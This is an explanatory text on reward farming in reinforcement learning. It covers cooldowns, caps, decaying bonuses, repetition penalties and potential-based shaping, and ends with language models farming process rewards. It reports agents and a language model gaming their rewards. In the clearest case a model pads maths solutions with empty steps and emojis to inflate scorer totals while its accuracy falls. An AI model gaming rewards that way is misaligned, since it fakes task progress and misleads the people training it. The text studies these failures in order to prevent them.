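A one-time flag doesn't cap the bonus for writing tests, even if the flag never resets. Each test earns its 0.05 only once, but the controller can always request another test, which has its own flag.

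*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an office robot that earns reward for cleaning up messes and "may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward." Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner dumped out the same dirt again, which a designer could in principle stop by marking each mess as already rewarded. But the office robot could knock over a fresh cup of coffee, and marking messes wouldn't help because the stain would be new. The robot is imaginary, but the students' controllers had the same opportunity with their tests.

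Flags that mark rewards as already collected limit the total reward only if the agent can't create new rewarded events. Crafter always has 22 achievements, and the football pitch always has ten regions. If there are n events and each gives a reward of b once, the agent can collect at most nb, which the designer can compare with the reward for finishing.

The office robot's designer could fix the list of rewarded messes by photographing the office at the start of the shift and rewarding the robot only for cleaning what is in the picture. The robot would then gain nothing by spilling coffee, but it would also have no reason to clean up coffee that somebody else spills at noon. To reward that cleanup too, the designer would need to know who caused the spill, which can be hard to decide if the robot left a full cup at the edge of a desk where someone was bound to knock it over.

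## What do cooldowns, caps, shrinking payments and penalties achieve?

A one-time reward doesn't suit an event that the agent ought to repeat. The office robot should clean up coffee spilled at noon as well as the mess it found in the morning, and a walking robot has to put its feet down thousands of times. For tasks like these, a designer can leave the reward repeatable but make the agent wait between rewards, limit their number, shrink them, or penalize repetition.

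### Making the agent wait

A *cooldown* is a minimum time between two payments for the same event. If the last payment came at step t₀, an event at step t earns

b if t − t₀ ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

where b is the payment and c is the length of the cooldown in steps. The first event always earns b.

In the lamp room, farming forever with a cooldown of c steps is worth 1/(1 − 0.99^c), which is 14.72 when c is 7 and 12.94 when c is 8. The designer's plan of flicking once and then going to the door is worth 13.27, so the agent leaves after one reward when c is 8 or more.

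To see why, consider the agent just after a payment. Leaving now is worth V, which is 12.39. Waiting for one more payment first is better only if

b · γ^(c−1) > (1 − γ^c) · V

The left side is the next reward, discounted for the wait. The right side is what the agent loses by reaching the door c steps later. The agent stops farming when the left side is smaller than the right. When c is 8, the left side is 0.93 and the right side is 0.96, so the agent stops.

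How much the agent loses by waiting depends on the rest of the task, so no single cooldown is right everywhere. If the door were 60 steps away, the agent would lose less by waiting, and the cooldown would have to be 12 steps. With the original distance and a discount factor of 0.999, it would have to be 66 steps.

Without discounting, the agent loses nothing by waiting until time runs short. With a cooldown of 8 steps, it can collect 23 payments by step 177 and still reach the door, which gives a return of 38, compared with 16 for the designer's plan. Even a cooldown of 100 steps leaves time for a second payment, so the agent still delays.

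A small penalty for each step removes this incentive. At 0.2 per step, waiting 8 steps loses 1.6 to earn a reward of 1. The designer's plan now returns 11.8, while farming until the last moment returns −1.4. With the cooldown, the penalty has to exceed only 0.125 per step, down from 0.5. The trip to the door still has a positive return up to a penalty of about 0.76, so the designer has a much wider range of values to choose from.

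An agent can still fail to learn a task even when finishing it would earn the most reward. ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes a simulated wolf that earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for hitting a rock, and lost 0.1 for every second it took. The wolf learned to run into a rock and end its life. A competent wolf would have scored higher by hunting, since even a catch after a full minute earns 4 points overall. But suppose a chase takes 20 seconds, which loses 2 points. A wolf that succeeds in fewer than one chase in ten then loses less by hitting the rock at once, and if it always does that, it never gets better at hunting.

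For the extreme case of this termination bias, *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that an ideal agent that receives only negative rewards will take any action certain to end its existence immediately. Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore turn an agent that avoids termination into one that seeks it.

### Can the agent see the timer?

A cooldown timer has to be visible to the agent for the same reason as a one-shot flag. In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023) tested how much visibility helps with rewards that depend on how often the agent has visited each place, which raise the same difficulty. In a maze where reaching the goal took 75 coordinated actions, agents using three of the learning algorithms performed almost as well as possible only when they could see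 the visit counts. One of those three algorithms had a memory and could in principle have learned to count visits itself, but it also did better when it could see the counts.

There is an exception when nothing in the environment happens by chance and every episode starts the same way. *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues, 2023) proves that under these conditions, an agent that sees its current state and the clock can do as well as one that remembers everything. In the lamp room, such an agent could learn a timetable, flicking the switch at steps 1, 9 and 17 without seeing the cooldown timer.

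Showing the agent the cooldown timer helps it pursue whatever the reward favours, but doesn't discourage farming. If the cooldown is too short, the agent will use the timer to collect the reward more promptly each time it becomes available again.

### Contact rewards with a clock

Robots that walk provide the most common example of a contact reward with a timing rule. In Girgin, Castelblanco and colleagues (2026), *Affordance-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Pedipulation*, a four-legged robot earns a reward each time a foot touches the ground after a spell in the air. Before weighting, the reward is

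time in the air − threshold

*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) encourages longer steps by rewarding each landing with the foot's time in the air, in seconds, minus 0.5. A foot that lands after 0.7 seconds earns 0.2, and one that lands after 0.1 seconds loses 0.4. A robot that vibrated its foot against the ground, like the soccer player vibrating beside the ball, would lose reward at every tap. This is stricter than an ordinary cooldown, under which an early repeat earns nothing.

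The formula has its own loopholes. A robot could hold one foot up for ten seconds and earn 9.5 when it put the foot down. Girgin and colleagues at least switch the reward off when the robot's commanded speed is close to zero, so the robot isn't rewarded for lifting its feet when it should be standing still. A foot that never leaves the ground also avoids the loss for short steps. *Learning to Walk in Minutes* reports that its robots often learned odd habits, such as dragging a leg, until the researchers tuned the reward weights. The air-time term may have contributed, though the paper doesn't say so.

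Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, trained a simulated rat on a task with a stricter rule. The rat has to find an orb, touch it with a forepaw, and touch it again 700 to 900 milliseconds later. Each touch earns a reward, but a mistimed second touch brings a time-out, so neither tapping as fast as possible nor leaning on the orb until the window has passed works.

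The rat received no signal telling it how much time had passed, but its neural network had a memory and had apparently learned to track time. When Merel and colleagues recorded the network's activity, different units peaked one after another, evenly covering the interval between the two taps.

The window does more to prevent repeated collection of the second touch's reward than of the first's. A rat that touched an orb, ignored the second tap and sat out the penalty could presumably earn the first reward again. As in the lamp room, whether this would be worthwhile depends on the length of the time-out and the size of the two rewards. The trained rats did learn the two-tap sequence.

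### Limiting the total

A *cap* lets the agent earn the reward only a certain number of times. After n events, the total is

b · min(n, m)

where m is the cap. Prajapat and colleagues use this formula for an agent that has to collect a set number of items from each of several groups on a grid, much like the counter for cobblestones in Minecraft.

A cap limits the total reward from farming, whatever the discount factor and however fast the agent learns to repeat the event. But the agent may collect everything up to the cap before it does anything else. Suppose the lamp can give its reward five times. Each extra flick adds nearly 1 to the agent's return at γ = 0.99, while the two-step delay in reaching the door takes away only about 0.25. So the agent flicks the lamp five times and reaches the door on step 29 instead of step 21. A cap of 50 would delay it until step 119, and a cap of 90 or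 more wouldn't restrain an undiscounted agent, since it has time for only 90 flicks before it must leave.

A delay of eight steps is probably harmless, but a cap is hard to choose when the designer doesn't know how often the event will be needed. If an office robot is rewarded for cleaning up only ten messes, it has no reason to clean up the eleventh, and on a tidy day it still has a reason to spill coffee until it reaches ten.

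### Making each payment smaller

Instead of stopping the payments suddenly, the designer can reduce them. Prajapat and colleagues study the general case, in which visiting a place is worth less if the agent has already visited it or somewhere similar. Formally, if A is a set of visits and B is a larger set that contains A, adding a new visit v must satisfy

F(A + v) − F(A) ≥ F(B + v) − F(B)

where F is the total reward for a set. Such a reward suits a drone that surveys wildlife, because a second photograph of the same patch of forest adds little.

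For one lamp, the designer only has to choose how quickly the reward shrinks. The table compares four schedules, where n is the number of flicks. The last column ignores the time limit.

| Payment for the nth flick | Total for 90 flicks | Total for unlimited flicks | Flicks before leaving, at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | unlimited | never leaves |
| 1/√n | 17.6 | unlimited | 16 |
| 1/n | 5.1 | unlimited | 4 |
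| Halves each time | 2.0 | 2 | 3 |

The 1/n payments in the third row become tiny, but their undiscounted sum still grows without limit. It passes the door's reward of 15 after about 1.8 million flicks. Halving the payment each time keeps the sum below 2. This difference matters if the agent has no discount, no step cost and no time limit, because 1/n payments then let it collect any amount by staying longer.

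With discounting, the choice of schedule matters much less. The agent leaves when the next reward is smaller than the loss from another lap, which happens in 16 flicks even under the slowest-shrinking schedule. A modest step penalty has the same effect. At 0.15 per step, the penalty for a two-step lap is 0.3, so an undiscounted agent that earns 1/n for the nth flick would stop after three flicks. Without discounting or a step penalty, the agent would farm until the last moment under all four schedules, since every extra flick still adds some reward.

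The best-known use of shrinking payments is the *count-based exploration bonus*, which gives an agent extra reward for visiting unfamiliar states. The bonus is usually proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited the state. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that in problems small enough to list every state, this bonus balances exploring against collecting known rewards almost as well as possible.

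If a designer makes the bonus shrink faster to deter farming, it can fade before the agent has learned enough about a state to judge it. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that no algorithm whose bonus shrinks as fast as 1/N can guarantee near-optimal behaviour after a reasonable amount of experience.

The effect also depends on when the count N resets. If N covers the whole of training, the bonus gradually disappears. If N resets at the start of each episode, the agent can collect the large early bonuses again every episode, so a farming policy still earns as much per episode as it did at the start of training.

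An agent can also slow the decline by rotating between events that are counted separately. With the 1/√n schedule, 100 flicks of one lamp earn 18.6, while 25 flicks of each of four lamps earn 34.6. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) found a similar effect in an imaginary machine with an alarm that may ring one day. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine to find out whether the alarm will ever ring, after which a display stays off, or skip the inspection and keep the display on. The display shows a changing mixture of digits and colours that reveals nothing about the alarm.

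To encourage exploration, the agent earns a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of times it has seen the current observation. If it inspects the machine, it sees almost nothing but zeros afterwards, so the bonus falls quickly. If it plays with the display, its observations are spread over several labels, so each count rises more slowly and the bonus falls more slowly too. Viteri and colleagues prove that for any run of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximizes the bonus skips the inspection, even though the inspection would reveal the one fact worth knowing.

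### Charging for repetition

The remaining option is to penalize each repeat. If a repeat earns b and incurs a penalty d, farming is still worthwhile if b − d exceeds the reward lost by spending time on it. In the lamp room, a penalty of 0.2 on each repeat leaves the agent 0.8 per lap, so it keeps flicking.

Mudireddy and Patibandla built a system of such penalties into *PokeRL*, their version of Pokémon Red. Early agents had paced back and forth between two tiles, because every move earned a small reward. The system has three layers:

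- It counts the agent's visits to each tile and subtracts a little reward after three visits in an episode, and more after five.
- It searches the last 20 actions for patterns, such as two buttons in alternation, and penalises them. Breaking out of a pattern earns a small bonus.
- It penalises the agent for returning again and again to the area around a recent position.

A separate rule subtracts 0.1 after three presses of the same button in a row, and another 0.2 after five.

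Mudireddy and Patibandla call an episode a *loop episode* if the agent visits one position more than 10 times or triggers the pattern detector more than 20 times. In samples of 1,000 episodes, the share of loop episodes fell from 41.2% without the three layers to 4.7% with them.

This is a large drop, but the measure relies on the same visit counts and pattern detector as the penalties. An agent that walked ten times around a circuit of 50 tiles would visit each tile only ten times, so 500 steps of going in circles might not count as looping. The paper gives success rates for the finished system, such as leaving the house in about 65% of episodes, but none without the penalties, so it doesn't show how much more often the agents succeeded with them.

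The penalties probably worked because walking somewhere new already earned more than pacing, and they widened the gap. Moving to another tile seems to earn about 1.2, including a bonus for distance, and a first visit earns 0.5 more. The penalties range from 0.02 to 0.2, so pacing probably still earned a positive reward. The penalties may be less effective once the agent has visited every tile within reach.

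When Mudireddy and Patibandla tried larger penalties, training collapsed, and they had to make the penalties about ten times smaller. A penalty large enough to cancel the reward for a loop can also outweigh the rewards that teach the agent to move at all.

Penalties also apply to repetition that the task requires. A player in Pokémon Red often has to walk back through the same doorway, or press the A button several times to get through a conversation. Mudireddy and Patibandla mention that a person sometimes had to step in during tests to advance the text. They don't explain why, but a penalty for pressing A repeatedly may have contributed.

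An agent can avoid a penalty for recent repetition by making its loop longer. Suppose the undiscounted lamp room had a penalty of 2 for switching the lamp on fewer than 20 steps after the last time. The agent would wait 20 steps between switches, collect the lamp reward nine times and then go to the door, for a return of 24 instead of 16. The penalty would act as a 20-step cooldown, and the agent would still have a reason to stay until the last moment.

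## Can a reward be written so that a loop earns nothing?

Mudireddy and Patibandla had to guess the size of their penalties, and when they guessed too high, training collapsed. A designer can avoid the guesswork by making the penalty for undoing something equal to the reward for doing it. A loop of any length then earns nothing, and the reward code doesn't have to count visits or time the agent's actions.

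Klassen's simplified bicycle ride has a road with four positions and a goal beyond the last one that gives a reward of 100. The original bonus for a step forward is larger than the total penalty for stepping forward and back. The designer repairs the reward by giving the positions scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and replacing the bonus with the change in score on each step.

| Move | No bonus | Bonus for forward steps only | Change in score |
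|---|---|---|---|
| Step forward | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back | −2 | 1 | −2 |

The lap now loses 2, as it did before the designer added any bonus, but each forward step still earns 2. Going straight to the goal from the first position earns 106 with the bonus and 97 without it. Taking one step back on the way earns 104 with the bonus and 95 without it. The difference is 9 on every route, so the bonus doesn't favour any of them.

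### The rule and its proof

In their 1999 paper, Ng, Harada and Russell turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its *potential* (Φ is the Greek letter phi). When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task's own reward. This is *potential-based shaping*. In Klassen's example there is no discounting, so γ is 1 and F is simply the change in score.

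To see what the agent earns from F over a whole episode, suppose it passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. Its discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to every other term in the middle, and the sum shrinks to

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

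Such a sum is called a *telescoping* sum. The agent cannot change Φ(s₀), because s₀ is its starting state. If the episode never ends and γ is below 1, the other term approaches zero, provided the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends, the designer makes that term zero by giving the end state a potential of 0.

Either way, shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same. This holds along every path the agent might take, so it also holds on average when the environment involves chance. It also holds when the agent can't see the whole state, which is an advantage over a hidden one-shot flag.

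An agent can earn a positive shaping reward on single steps around a loop, but it can't raise its total by going round. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore calls it too strong to say, as people sometimes do, that a loop produces no shaping reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: if a shaping reward depends only on the step the agent takes and doesn't have the form above, adding it changes the best policy in at least one task. This result applies to a designer who knows nothing about the task in advance. *Inverse RL*, a set of lecture notes, adds that other bonuses may also be harmless for one particular environment and task reward. The checkpoints in Zhai and colleagues' grid are an example. A designer who uses such a bonus has to check the task for loops, a check that potential-based shaping makes unnecessary for the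 shaping reward.

### Back to the lamp

In the lamp room, let the potential be 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off, with γ at 0.99. Switching the lamp on earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99, and switching it off earns 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1. The −1 comes one step later, so it is discounted to −0.99, and the two rewards sum to zero. Flicking the switch forever therefore earns a discounted total of 0 instead of 50.25.

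The agent also loses 0.01 on every step it spends in the room with the lamp on, and another 1 when it goes through the door, because the end of the episode has a potential of 0. If the agent follows the designer's plan of switching the lamp on and leaving, these losses cancel the reward for the switch. The plan returns 12.27, all of it from the door, while walking straight to the door returns 12.39.

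So the best policy is to ignore the lamp. That suits the designer, who wanted the lamp on only to help the agent find the door. Once the agent knows the way, switching the lamp on wastes a step. With a one-shot flag, the agent would still switch it on in every episode to collect the point. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) likewise notes that a one-time bonus prevents repeated collection but can still change which route the agent prefers.

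The same rule works for contact rewards. If the potential is 1 while a robot is touching the ball and 0 otherwise, the robot earns 0.99 for making contact, loses 1 for letting go, and loses 0.01 for each step it stays in contact, so the vibrating soccer player would earn nothing from touching the ball repeatedly.

Some events, such as ringing a bell, leave no visible change, so the designer has to add a record of them to the state. In one experiment Klassen presents, an agent has to collect four numbered items in order. The state records how many it has collected, and the potential rises with that number.

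### The end of the episode

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that shaping can change which outcome an agent prefers if a final state has a potential other than 0. In his example, the agent chooses between two final states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the first is worth 100 + 10γ and the second 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the second whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.1.

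Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step. This doesn't work, because the agent keeps the shaping reward it earned on earlier steps. With a final potential of 0, the last step cancels all the shaping reward the agent has built up.

A time limit also ends the episode, which a programmer can easily overlook. Suppose the potential in the undiscounted lamp room is the number of steps the agent has taken towards the door, so that it reaches 19 beside the door. The programmer sets the potential to 0 beyond the door but doesn't reset it when time runs out. Going through the door then returns 15, but waiting beside it until step 200 returns 19, so the agent would walk up to the door and stop there.

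Discounting makes this leftover smaller in long episodes. For a navigation task limited to 324 steps, *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) calculates that the leftover can change the difference between two policies' returns by at most 2γ^324 times the largest potential. That is about 8% of the largest potential when γ is 0.99.

The correct treatment also depends on the training code. If the code adds an estimate of future reward at an artificial time limit, as Pardo and colleagues recommend, the potential should keep its usual value there. The agent's estimate is already lower by Φ, so setting the potential to 0 would subtract Φ twice.

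Even a potential of 0 in the right place can mislead an agent while it learns. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained agents to cross a grid with a penalty of 1 for every step. In one version, they lowered all the potentials by about 20 to offset this penalty. The agent then got about 20 points back on whichever step the episode ended, including when it ran out of time. In some runs the agent learned quickly, but in others it got stuck moving back and forth into the square where time had previously run out.

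The end condition also explains why a step penalty can lead an agent to end an episode too early. Müller and Kudenko note that adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). With a penalty of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the potential is 10. Proper shaping would subtract this 10 at the end of the episode, but an ordinary step penalty doesn't, so any ending is worth nearly 10 points more.

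### Leaving out the discount

Designers often drop γ from the formula and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Crafter's health reward has this form. Without discounting the two formulas are identical, but if the agent discounts its rewards, they differ:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is proper shaping, which can't change the ranking of policies. The rest is an extra reward of (1 − γ)Φ at every step, with Φ taken at the state where the step ends, so the agent is rewarded for staying where the potential is high.

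The table shows the returns in the lamp room with γ at 0.99 and no time limit. The end state always has a potential of 0.

| Policy | With the discount, any Φ(on) | Without it, Φ(on) = 1 | Without it, Φ(on) = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the door | 12.39 | 12.39 | 12.39 |
| Switch the lamp on, then go to the door | 12.27 | 12.45 | 17.73 |
| Flick the switch forever | 0 | 0.50 | 15.08 |
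| Switch the lamp on and stay | 0 | 1 | 30 |

With a potential of 1, the error hardly matters, because the agent still leaves after switching the lamp on. With a potential of 30, more than the door's reward, it stays in the lit room forever. Farming the switch is never the best choice in this example, because the agent earns more by keeping the lamp on.

### MiRA

In *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) deliberately dropped the discount. They trained language models to carry out tasks on websites, such as creating a private project or finding out when an order will arrive. Across 812 such tasks, 42% to 49% of failures came from agents that got stuck partway, often repeating the same few actions.

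Their method, MiRA, uses a larger language model to divide each task into subgoals. A separate network learns to estimate the agent's progress as a number P between 0 and 1. The agent earns 1 for completing the task, plus a shaping reward of

α[P(s′) − P(s)]

where α (alpha) sets the weight of the shaping. The discount factor is 0.9, so the extra reward for lingering is a tenth of the weighted progress score on each step.

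Wang and colleagues say that the guarantee doesn't apply to MiRA, because the discount is missing and because the network that estimates the chance of success learns only from final outcomes, not from the shaping rewards. An earlier version of their paper, *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), claimed that the shaping would not bias the optimal policy away from completing the task.

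Losing the guarantee probably doesn't encourage much looping here. Suppose an agent could complete and undo one of four subgoals every two steps. With α at 0.3, each lap would be worth 0.3 × 0.25 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.0075, and looping forever would be worth about 0.04. Completing the task on the eleventh step is worth 0.35, and MiRA's agents took a median of 11 actions per task.

MiRA did improve the agents. On 165 tasks, the open model Gemma3-12B succeeded 43.0% of the time with MiRA and 35.1% with WebRL, an earlier method that Wang and colleagues ran with the same model and training budget. On the full set of 812 tasks, the rates were 30.4% and 24.0%. With a smaller model, Llama3.1-8B, the rates were closer, at 41.2% and 38.8%, each with a standard error of more than a point.

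MiRA reduced the Gemma model's rate of getting stuck partway from about 33% before reinforcement learning to about 21% after. But the trained agents stopped with a wrong answer more often, at a rate of about 31%. Wang and colleagues think this happened because training rewards successful endings so highly that agents try to finish even when they aren't sure.

In a separate validation test, agents succeeded 36.4% of the time with the weight α at 0.3, about 31% with α at 0.1 or less, and only 25.5% to 28.5% with α between 0.5 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to agents pursuing subgoals at the expense of the task. The missing discount may have contributed, but none of the five configurations in their main comparison restores it. Large shaping rewards can disrupt learning even when the guarantee holds.

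### A running robot

One practical reason to leave out the discount is that it can penalize progress. With γ at 0.9, an agent that raises its progress score from 0.75 to 0.80 gets a proper shaping reward, with the discount included, of 0.9 × 0.80 − 0.75 = −0.03. Müller and Kudenko show that this happens whenever the potential Φ(s) is positive and rises by less than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ. The penalty is correct over the whole episode, but it misleads the agent on that step.

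In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) taught a simulated humanoid to run. Training became unstable when the shaping formula included the discount, so they removed it from the formula but kept it in the rest of the algorithm. They acknowledge that this technically gives up the guarantee.

The study compared three sets of rewards, with ten training runs for each. The basic set mainly rewarded the robot for matching a commanded speed and turning rate. Direct shaping added a reward at every time step for staying upright, keeping its body at a height of 0.60 metres, and holding its legs straight and symmetrical. The potential-based version turned the same three measures into potentials, so the robot earned reward only for improving them.

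The potential-based robots learned only slightly faster and ended with a slightly higher score on the basic rewards. Their results were more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for the basic rewards alone. They also ran at an average body height of 0.639 metres, while the directly shaped robots stayed at 0.596, close to the 0.60 target the designers had chosen by hand. Apparently that target wasn't the best height for running.

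Potential-based shaping showed its clearest benefit when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping reward from a tenth to ten times its usual value. Direct shaping did badly at high weights because the robots gave up running well to collect the shaping reward. Robots trained with potential-based shaping were much less sensitive to the weights.

The formula for the missing discount explains why. With γ at 0.99, the version Jeon and colleagues used is proper shaping plus a hundredth of the direct reward. Even when they multiplied its weight by ten, the part that could change the best policy was only a tenth of direct shaping at the original weight.

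### A starting guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found a simpler way to think about potential-based shaping. He compared two Q-learning agents. One receives the shaping reward, and the other instead starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(s) for every action in state s. If both agents have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amount at every step.

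The reason is visible in the error that Q-learning tries to reduce. For the agent with the shaping reward, this error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Grouping each potential with the estimate for its state gives

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

which is the error for the agent that started with higher estimates. The two agents also choose actions in the same way, as long as their choices depend only on the differences between estimates. Most common methods of choosing actions meet this condition.

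Shaping therefore acts like a first guess about which states are promising. An agent that starts out believing a lit lamp is worth 1 will correct this belief with experience, unless it really earns 1 for each flick.

A bad guess can make learning very slow. Wiewiora warns that if an agent's initial estimates are too low, the time it takes to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task. Designers can now ask an AI model for the potential, as in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), and the guarantee holds even if the model's estimates of the states are wrong. But *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) stresses that the guarantee covers only which policies are best, and that a bad potential can delay learning by any amount.

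Even with a perfect potential, an agent may learn slowly if its initial estimates are poor. Müller and Kudenko tested Q-learning on a 25 by 25 grid, using the true value of each state as its potential. The best action always has a shaped reward of 0, and every worse action has a negative one. Agents whose estimates started at 0 learned the route quickly, but those that started at 1 or −1 still hadn't settled on it after 100,000 steps. An agent that starts at 1 has to try every action, perhaps several times, before the best one stands out. An agent that starts at −1 may stick with a poor action because even that turns out better than expected.

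Wiewiora proved the equivalence for agents that store a separate estimate for each action in each state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* cautions against assuming it holds for neural networks or for every learning algorithm. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* examines PPO, an algorithm that learns from rewards over short stretches of an episode, before the shaping terms have cancelled. It predicts that shaping will make agents in its navigation task die more often early in training, even though the best policy is unchanged.

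### When the task itself pays for loops

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies, even if the original reward ranks a bad policy first. If the designer keeps the original reward of 1 per flick and adds a potential, flicking the switch forever is still worth 50.25 and remains the best policy. The designer has to remove the lamp's reward from the task reward and turn it into a potential.

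The boat in CoastRunners would have been harder to fix this way. OpenAI used the game's score as the task reward, so adding a potential based on progress around the course would have left circling in the lagoon just as attractive. Müller and Kudenko similarly point out that shaping can't give an agent a reason to prefer the goal to other endings if the task reward doesn't.

The healing reward in Pokémon Red is a better candidate. If its designers had made the party's health a potential, the agent would have lost reward for each hit and regained it by healing, so Bulbasaur's long battles with Zubats would have earned nothing from healing. A potential might also have kept some of the encouragement to heal that the agents lost when Pleines and colleagues removed the reward. Eventually, though, the agents would have healed only as much as it helped them earn their other rewards.

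## Do language models farm rewards in training?

Language models do farm rewards in training, and the clearest measured case comes from mathematics. A single reward for reaching the right answer gives little guidance about which parts of a long solution were good, so many designers add a *process reward*, a reward for each step of the model's reasoning or tool use.

The lamp room example applies fairly directly to language models. An episode is one attempt at a problem, a step is a line of reasoning or a command to a tool, and the rewarded event is a step that some scorer rates highly. The limit on response length replaces the time limit. Repeating the rewarded event is even easier for a model, because it can just write another line, while the agent in the lamp room had to switch the lamp off before it could switch it on again.

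Farming is in one respect easier for a designer to prevent in a language model. The agent with the bell couldn't detect whether it had already rung it, but everything a language model writes stays in the text, where both the model and the scorer can read it. The scorer could therefore give no reward for a line that repeats an earlier one, but it often fails to detect the repetition.

### Reasoning steps that go nowhere

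Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small open model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, to solve maths problems. Apart from a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, a solution with K steps earned

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K + 5C

where r_k is a score between 0 and 1 for step k, and C is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Six good steps were therefore worth more than a right answer. As in the undiscounted lamp room, a bigger final reward wouldn't have removed the incentive to add steps, because a padded solution can collect it too.

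The scores came from a *process reward model*, a neural network that judges single steps. A larger model produced its training labels by trying to complete each partial solution eight times. If any attempt reached the right answer, the latest step counted as correct.

This way of labelling probably caused part of the trouble. A pointless line doesn't prevent a good solver from finishing the problem, so it would count as correct if the steps before it were sound. In Marklund and colleagues' terms, the label measures the value of the position the model has reached, and the training then gave that value as a reward on every step.

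The model learned to write solutions with more and more steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence that begins 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula" without doing either. These scored 0.98 and 0.96. Later steps were a single word or an emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20, which still added to the total. The whole solution scored 146.42 in total. A right answer adds at most 5 and each step at most 1, so the solution must have had over 140 steps.

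Accuracy on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, fell from 24.9% before training to 11.2% after one pass through the training data, and fell further after that. In principle the model could have padded its solutions and still answered correctly, like the agent that farms the lamp and leaves at the last moment. Perhaps it answered wrongly because the empty steps had replaced the reasoning it needed to find an answer.

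Gao and colleagues also tested the scorer without any training. They took a correct solution and either added nonsense steps to the end or repeated a step from the middle. Both changes raised the total score. Subtracting a penalty for each step didn't fix this. Dividing the total by the number of steps didn't fully fix it either, because a solution that repeated its last sentence often enough could still score higher than the original.

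### Clip and Delta

They proposed two remedies that change how the scores become rewards. The first, *Clip*, sets a threshold η (eta) and gives step k a reward of

min(r_k − η, 0)

A step that scores at least η earns nothing, and a worse one loses reward, so no step can add to the total.

The second, *Delta*, subtracts the score of the next step:

- steps 1 to K − 2 earn r_k − r_(k+1)
- step K − 1 earns r_(K−1)
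- the last step earns nothing from the scorer, because the reward for a right answer already covers it

The total then telescopes:

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + (r_(K−2) − r_(K−1)) + r_(K−1) = r₁

However many steps the model writes, the process rewards add up to the score of the first one.

Suppose a solution has four steps that score 0.9, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9, and the Clip threshold is 0.8. The table leaves out the reward for a right answer.

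| Solution | Sum of scores | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original four steps | 3.4 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Ten copies of the third step added | 12.4 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Ten nonsense steps added at the end, each scoring 0.2 | 5.4 | −6.1 | 0.9 |

With the plain sum, the version with ten copies and a wrong answer earns 12.4, more than the 8.4 for the original with a right answer. Neither remedy gives the copies any reward, and Clip also penalizes the nonsense.

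Although Delta's total depends only on the first step, the model still learns from the other scores. The learning algorithm credits each step with the rewards from that point onwards, and from step k these add up to r_k. A bad step therefore gets less credit than a good one, but no step gets credit for the number of steps that follow it.

Delta resembles potential-based shaping but subtracts in the opposite order, so it keeps pushing the model towards steps that the scorer rates highly. A process reward is meant to do this, but if the scorer is wrong, there is no guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

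Clip's rewards are never positive, so a model loses the least reward by writing few steps, a mild form of termination bias. The reward of 5 for a right answer probably outweighs this bias.

| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.9% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% |
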